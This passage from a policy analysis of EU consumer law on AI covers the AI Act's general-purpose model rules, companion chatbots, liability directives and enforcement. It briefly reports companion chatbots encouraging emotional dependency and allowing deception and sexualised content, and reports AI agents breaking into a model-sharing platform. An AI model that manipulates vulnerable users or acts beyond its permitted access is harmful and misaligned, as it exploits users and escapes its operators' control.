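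Data protection authorities have continued to take the lead in Europe. In May 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis, and for its inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. The Dutch authority complained that companion apps rarely or never referred users in a crisis to professional help, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection*. The GDPR, the data protection law these authorities enforce, clearly covers chatbots. Italy could use it to punish Luka for failing to check ages, but none of its articles forbids making people emotionally dependent.

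American officials have relied more on consumer protection and political pressure. CNN (2025) reported that two senators wrote to the makers of Character.AI, Chai and Replika in April 2025 to ask about their safety measures. Utah's consumer protection division sued Snap in June 2025 over its My AI chatbot. A European consumer authority could in principle bring a similar case under the law on unfair commercial practices.

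### The dispute over foundation models

Negotiators on the AI Act had to decide whether to regulate chatbots for what they are or for how people use them. The Council had settled its position in December 2022, just as ChatGPT was spreading. That position would have applied the duties for high-risk systems to any general-purpose AI that could serve a high-risk purpose, unless the provider's instructions ruled out all such purposes in good faith.

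The exception's effect depended almost entirely on how authorities read the words "good faith". No provider can guarantee that nobody will use its chatbot to screen job applicants, so a strict reading would make nearly every chatbot high-risk. Under a loose reading, a disclaimer would be enough to avoid the duties.

Parliament took a different approach in June 2023. It added the term "foundation model" to the text and gave providers of all such models duties regardless of risk category, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains. These providers would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and the rule of law, control the quality of their data and keep technical documentation. Providers of generative models would also have to put safeguards against illegal output in place and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

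BEUC backed Parliament's position and, in its July 2023 paper for the trilogue, also asked for more openness, as Agence Europe reported. It wanted companies to publish their risk assessments, with a short, less technical version for consumers, and to be barred from selling a system if they found a risk they could not mitigate. In *AI Act* (2023), a letter to negotiators on 2 October, BEUC warned that rules limited to high-risk uses would barely cover ChatGPT or Replika. It also opposed limiting the rules to large companies, arguing that a small company can do just as much harm to a consumer and that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently.

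Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a compromise with tiers. A note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets it out in detail:

- Every provider of a foundation model would document its training and testing and give other businesses the information they needed to build on it safely.
- Providers of "very capable" models, identified mainly by the computing power used in training, would also have to assess and reduce risks. Outside experts would search the models for weaknesses, and independent auditors would check compliance regularly.
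- General-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users would need risk assessments and outside testing as well. Both numbers were provisional.

BEUC objected on 23 October that the scheme was unclear and complex, and that only systems from very large companies might be adequately regulated. According to Mangin, in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*, some fifteen start-up associations also complained about ambiguity that day and thought the duties would be too heavy.

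There is a good case for the tiers. A flaw in a model that thousands of businesses build on will turn up in thousands of products, and those businesses usually can't look inside the model to fix it, so it makes sense to test such a model most thoroughly. Outside testing is also expensive, and requiring it of a small team whose model only translates recipes would be wasteful. Spain had also allowed for mistakes. A new AI Office could treat a model below the computing threshold as very capable, and negotiators could consider extending duties to smaller systems that proved risky.

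ChatGPT would almost certainly have ended up in the upper tiers, so BEUC's warning about it applied to the Council's earlier position but not to the compromise. Replika is a better example for BEUC because it has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and its risk comes from imitating a partner for people who may be lonely, not from the computing power that went into its model. Tiers based on size and capability can work well for the underlying models but are a poor way to identify dangerous products.

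The talks nearly failed in November. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules, and a meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. In DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), technology industry associations objected that day to "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, by contrast, feared that a collapse of the talks would leave almost 500 million people unprotected.

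### The rules on general-purpose models

The political deal of December 2023 kept the tiers but dropped the requirement for independent audits. BEUC immediately objected that the models behind systems like ChatGPT would not have to be independently audited, and that the public would learn too little about them. The October compromise, which BEUC had criticised for its scope, was closer to what BEUC wanted on audits than the law that followed.

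Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It must also keep technical documentation and inform the businesses that build on the model, though open-source providers are largely exempt from these two duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. It may do the testing itself. The number of users is now only one factor the Commission can consider when deciding whether a model belongs in this group.

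The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but it doesn't have to. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models unless, for example, a model is about as safe as one already tested. This gives BEUC part of what it wanted, but only from companies that sign, and Meta refused.

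These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. BEUC's complaint about transparency still holds, because most of the documentation goes to the authorities and other businesses. Consumers can read a summary of the training content but have no right to see a risk assessment.

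### Companion chatbots

BEUC's concern has since shifted towards companion apps, which the model rules hardly address. For the 2026 report, the Sciences Po clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI while posing as different kinds of vulnerable user. Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependency. When a tester asked it to be his girlfriend, it agreed and said it had thought of asking the same thing. Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. My AI restricted some features for young people but still raised concerns.

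Tests like these are better evidence than news reports because other researchers can repeat them. They show how the products behave but not how many people come to harm. The clinic also cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which nearly one in five teenagers said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had such a relationship themselves could be much lower, because if one pupil has an AI girlfriend and the whole class knows, every pupil in the class can truthfully answer yes.

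The clinic wants effective age checks, parental oversight and limits on sexual or emotionally manipulative conversations with minors. It also wants the AI Act to impose stricter duties on the most immersive companions and to recognise that dependency can be a harm even without physical injury. The Act's recitals already mention psychological health in connection with the ban on manipulation. Proving that the harm was "significant" and that the app's design caused it would be harder, so a clearer definition might help less than the clinic hopes.

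Its proposals for the Digital Fairness Act avoid some of this difficulty. BEUC and the clinic suggest banning features designed to be addictive, personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses, and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. An authority could check whether a chatbot calls itself a therapist without tracing anyone's illness to it. Addictive design would be harder to define, because a companion that remembers its user's troubles and is always available may be addictive for the same reasons people find it comforting.

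## Compensation, complaints and enforcement when AI harms a consumer

As part of its case for new liability rules, BEUC argued in April 2025 that most people harmed by AI know that something has gone wrong but not which part of the supply chain caused it. For example, if a smart oven switches itself on and starts a fire, the cause could be the oven, its app, an update or a cloud service, and each may come from a different company.

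The argument fits products like this better than decisions about people. Someone turned down by an insurer knows which company did it, but not whether software made the decision or what data it used. Other people never learn that they were harmed. For example, a customer who pays too much because of a biased score will usually assume that this is the normal price. Easier rules of proof don't help people who never think of suing.

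### Fault and the burden of proof

How hard it is to win compensation depends on what the law requires and on who has to prove it.

| Rule | What the injured person must prove | How the company can defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for fault | Harm, careless or unlawful conduct, and a causal link between them | Show that it took reasonable care, or point to a gap in the proof |
| Liability without fault | Harm, a trigger such as a defect in a product, and a causal link | Dispute the trigger or the link; having been careful is no defence |
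| Rebuttable presumption | Certain facts, from which the court infers something harder to prove | Disprove the inference |
| Full reversal of the burden of proof | Usually just the harm and the company's involvement | Prove that it did nothing wrong or did not cause the harm |

A law can combine these rules. The revised Product Liability Directive imposes liability without fault and adds presumptions, while the AI Liability Directive would have still required fault but added a presumption about causation. The choice matters most when nobody can explain what an AI system did, because the consumer then loses the case under ordinary rules, while the company loses if the burden of proof is fully reversed.

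### The refused insurance policy

In BEUC's example, an insurer whose AI used biased or incorrect data refuses an applicant. Suppose the insurer bought the software from another company, and the applicant pays €400 a year more elsewhere.

Under ordinary fault rules, the applicant would have to prove that the insurer was careless, perhaps by never checking the data, and that this caused the refusal and the extra cost. The claim might still fail, because insurers are generally free to turn customers away, and some countries, including Germany, rarely compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

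Existing EU law helps some applicants more than BEUC's example suggests. If the facts point to discrimination by sex or ethnic origin, equality law requires the insurer to prove that it did not discriminate. If the insurer held false personal data, the GDPR gives a right to compensation, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the company must prove it was not at fault. Applicants have the least protection when the software penalises them for something equality law does not cover, such as the kind of phone they own.

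The revised Product Liability Directive does not cover the €400. It compensates injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains. It also makes manufacturers liable, not the businesses that use their products. The applicant therefore can't use it against the insurer, and a claim against the software company would fail because the loss is purely financial.

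The AI Liability Directive would have offered some help. If the claim was plausible, the applicant could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about the system, even before suing. If a company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. Once the applicant had established fault, and it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the fault had caused the output. The applicant would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss.

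Disclosure orders would have covered only high-risk systems. Under the final AI Act, an applicant for life or health insurance could have used them, but not an applicant for car insurance. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The draft's recitals also suggested that the draft did not cover harm from a human decision that software had merely informed, so an insurer might have escaped liability by having an employee approve each refusal. According to Verfassungsblog, courts could have closed this loophole where the employee relied heavily on the software.

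The draft did not clearly cover BEUC's own example of an insurance applicant with a false record of past claims. A business using a high-risk system would have been at fault if it ignored the instructions or gave the system data that was "not relevant" to its purpose, but a false claims record is still highly relevant to an insurer. Eurochambres' *European Commission’s proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), a paper from the European association of chambers of commerce, proposed making incorrect or biased data the test instead. That wording would have helped BEUC's applicant more than the Commission's.

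BEUC wanted a full reversal of the burden of proof. An applicant refused insurance would show the refusal and the extra cost, and the insurer would have to prove that its data was right or that it would have refused anyway. This is reasonable because the insurer has the records. But the law would still have to define when a refusal is wrongful, or every rejected applicant would have a claim.

### How BEUC's position developed

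BEUC did not always want a separate liability law for AI. In its January 2022 paper, it thought an ambitious revision of the Product Liability Directive could solve many of the problems, and worried that two sets of rules might overlap. Either way, it wanted businesses to carry the burden of proof in every liability dispute over automated decisions or machine learning. It argued that disclosure alone would not be enough, because most consumers can't interpret technical documents and companies could withhold them by citing trade secrets.

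The 2022 paper's main statistic, from a 2018 Commission report, is that 53% of rejected product liability claims failed because the claimant could not prove a defect and its link to the damage. Proof is therefore a common obstacle, but the figure covers products in general, and some of those claims may have failed because the product was not defective.

When the Commission published its two proposals in September 2022, Ursula Pachl said in BEUC's *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022) that the law would protect people better from a lawnmower that shredded their shoes than from a credit-scoring system that discriminated against them. The comparison is fair, because under product law the owner would be compensated for the shoes without having to prove fault. The revision also dropped the €500 minimum for property damage, which would have excluded most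 claims for shoes.

Neither the 2022 paper nor the web page for BEUC's May 2023 paper on the AI Liability Directive names Oliveira da Silva, so little connects him personally with the liability campaign. The 2021 paper that names him called for a right to compensation in the AI Act itself.

By 2025 BEUC was asking for liability without fault. Its German member, the consumer federation vzbv, had already called this "urgently needed" in its *Position Paper On AI Liability* (2022).

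### The opposition to easier claims

BusinessEurope's *Product liability and AI liability directives* (2023) argued that the two proposals would in practice make companies "guilty until proven innocent". The employers' group saw too little evidence that victims needed the help, and it feared mass claims financed by outside investors and "fishing expeditions" in which claimants demand documents in the hope of finding something.

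BusinessEurope's slogan overstates what the AI Liability Directive would have done, because claimants would have had to establish fault before a court presumed causation. The slogan much better describes the full reversal of the burden of proof that BEUC wanted. According to a guide on EUbusiness, the Commission rejected a reversal because the extra liability risk might hold back innovation.

The worry about disclosure is more convincing. Eurochambres pointed out that a "potential claimant" could be anyone considering a lawsuit, and that most national systems have no disclosure stage before a case begins. A competitor might pose as a victim to get a company's secrets. The draft limited disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, but gave judges little guidance on what that meant. Lawmakers could have addressed this worry by narrowing the definition of "potential claimant", as Eurochambres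 suggested, without dropping the directive. Eurochambres also saw benefits for its members, since a business harmed by another company's AI could have relied on the directive, whereas the Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons.

Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, wanted the Commission to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive and wait to see how the revised Product Liability Directive worked. Waiting makes sense for exploding batteries, but not for BEUC's example of a refused insurance policy, because the Product Liability Directive won't cover that loss however well it works. Insurers would also be the defendants in such cases.

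Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on it, disagreed. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the AI Act did not make the directive unnecessary, because the two laws do different jobs. Voss was right, but his argument does not answer opponents who think national liability law is good enough.

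Experts disagree about how well national law serves victims of AI harm. Peter Craddock, a technology lawyer, told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination can sue under national law and that national differences do not usually change the outcome much, but Verfassungsblog describes significantly different outcomes from country to country. There were few court cases about AI harm to settle the question. This is a fair point in BusinessEurope's favour, but BEUC would also expect few cases if the rules of proof discourage people from suing.

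### The withdrawal

The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Voss blamed industry lobbyists and said the Commission had "caved".

The official reason was at least partly true. The Council had not agreed a position in more than two years, and members of Parliament were divided. But Poland, which chaired the Council at the time, was interested in continuing the work, so it could have continued if the Commission had not withdrawn the proposal.

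BEUC and five other groups, including Mozilla and ARTICLE 19, wrote to two commissioners on 7 April. In their letter, published as CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), they asked for new rules that would at least include liability without fault. They argued that replacing 27 national systems with one would simplify the law, and that liability rules add no compliance costs before a product goes on sale. The second claim is too strong, because a careful company will buy insurance and keep more records once it knows people can sue it.

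The letter also complained that a consumer can't realistically prove that a particular AI system caused the harm, but its proposed remedy, liability without fault, wouldn't solve that problem. The consumer would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation. BEUC would also need a presumption of causation or the reversal of the burden of proof it had asked for in 2022.

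The Commission decided on 16 July 2025 to formally withdraw its AI liability proposal and published the notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Eight days after the decision, Parliament published a study that recommended liability without fault for high-risk AI, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy reported. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

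Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council". Socialist and Green members wanted liability rules back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from Voss's political group, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

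Recent incidents with AI agents have changed the focus of the argument. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This gives BEUC new allies, but a law about hacking by the most powerful models might not help the insurance applicant.

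### The revised Product Liability Directive

The other 2022 proposal became law, and it addresses much of BEUC's concern about physical products. The owner of the burnt kitchen can sue the oven's maker without knowing which component failed. Software now counts as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for defects that arise while it still controls the product, including those caused by bad or missing updates.

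A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, expect more claims as a result. The directive also covers psychological harm that a doctor can diagnose, so some users of companion chatbots may have a claim if they can show that the chatbot was defective.

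BEUC did not get a full reversal or the abolition of the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. BEUC had argued that this defence makes no sense for products that companies monitor and update after sale. The directive partly reflects this argument, because the defence depends on what was knowable for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. Countries may also keep existing rules that deny the defence, and Finland plans to do so.

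The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Anything sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software. Countries had until 9 December to write the rules into national law, and many were late. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from late summer 2026, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

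Some of the twelve, including Germany and the Netherlands, expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The delay matters because consumers generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has transposed it. Courts must read existing national law in line with the directive where they can, and a victim may be able to sue the state for transposing it late, but both routes are much harder than an ordinary claim.

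### Complaints, explanations and collective cases

In its 2021 paper, BEUC noted that the draft AI Act gave nothing to people harmed by an AI system. BEUC wanted them to be able to complain to an authority, go to court and be compensated for financial and other harm. Under its proposals, companies would also have to run their own complaint procedures and explain their decisions, and people would have a right to object and ask for a human to step in. Consumer organisations could bring cases on behalf of many people at once.

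The final Act contains three of these remedies. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the person to a decision. Parliament's 2023 text would have let people challenge an authority in court, as they can under the GDPR, but negotiators dropped that provision.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them and rely on most kinds of Annex III system. The business that made the decision must explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant for life insurance could use this right to find out whether false data led to the rejection, which would make a later claim easier. The right applies only to high-risk systems, so the omnibus delay may leave it with little effect until December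 2027.

A car insurance applicant has no right to an explanation under the AI Act but may have one under the GDPR. The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025 that people can demand a real explanation of how an automated decision used their data. BEUC wanted a right to an explanation in every case, whether or not the system used personal data. The two laws together fall short of that, but they come fairly close for most refusals by insurers and banks.

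Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions. BEUC thought such cases were consumers' only realistic chance of justice, since few people will sue over AI on their own. The addition was probably BEUC's most useful success on remedies, because a consumer organisation can now ask a court to stop an insurer from using an unlawful system without each customer having to prove a loss.

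The Representative Actions Directive lets an organisation claim compensation for consumers only where another law already entitles them to it, and the AI Act creates no such entitlement. Thousands of rejected applicants could join one case, but they would still have to rely on national fault rules, equality law or the GDPR. The AI Liability Directive would have made the fault rules easier to use.

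### The authorities

The Act gives individuals few rights, so consumers depend largely on authorities to act on their complaints. In 2021, BEUC asked for a body of technical experts to help national authorities. It also wanted the Commission to be able to investigate a risky system that affected consumers in several countries if no national authority had acted. The final Act created a scientific panel but left the supervision of ordinary AI systems mostly to national authorities.

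The Act requires those authorities to be independent and unbiased, and to have enough money and skilled staff. Countries were supposed to appoint them by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. A complaint about a life insurer will normally go to the country's financial supervisor, which knows insurance well but may have few people who can examine a scoring model.

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act more widely on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that about three weeks later the Commission asked several developers of general-purpose models about their safety practices. Uuk adds that Voss thinks enforcement is still too weak. There is not yet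 much to enforce for insurers' scoring systems, because the omnibus postponed the duties that a complaint would rely on.
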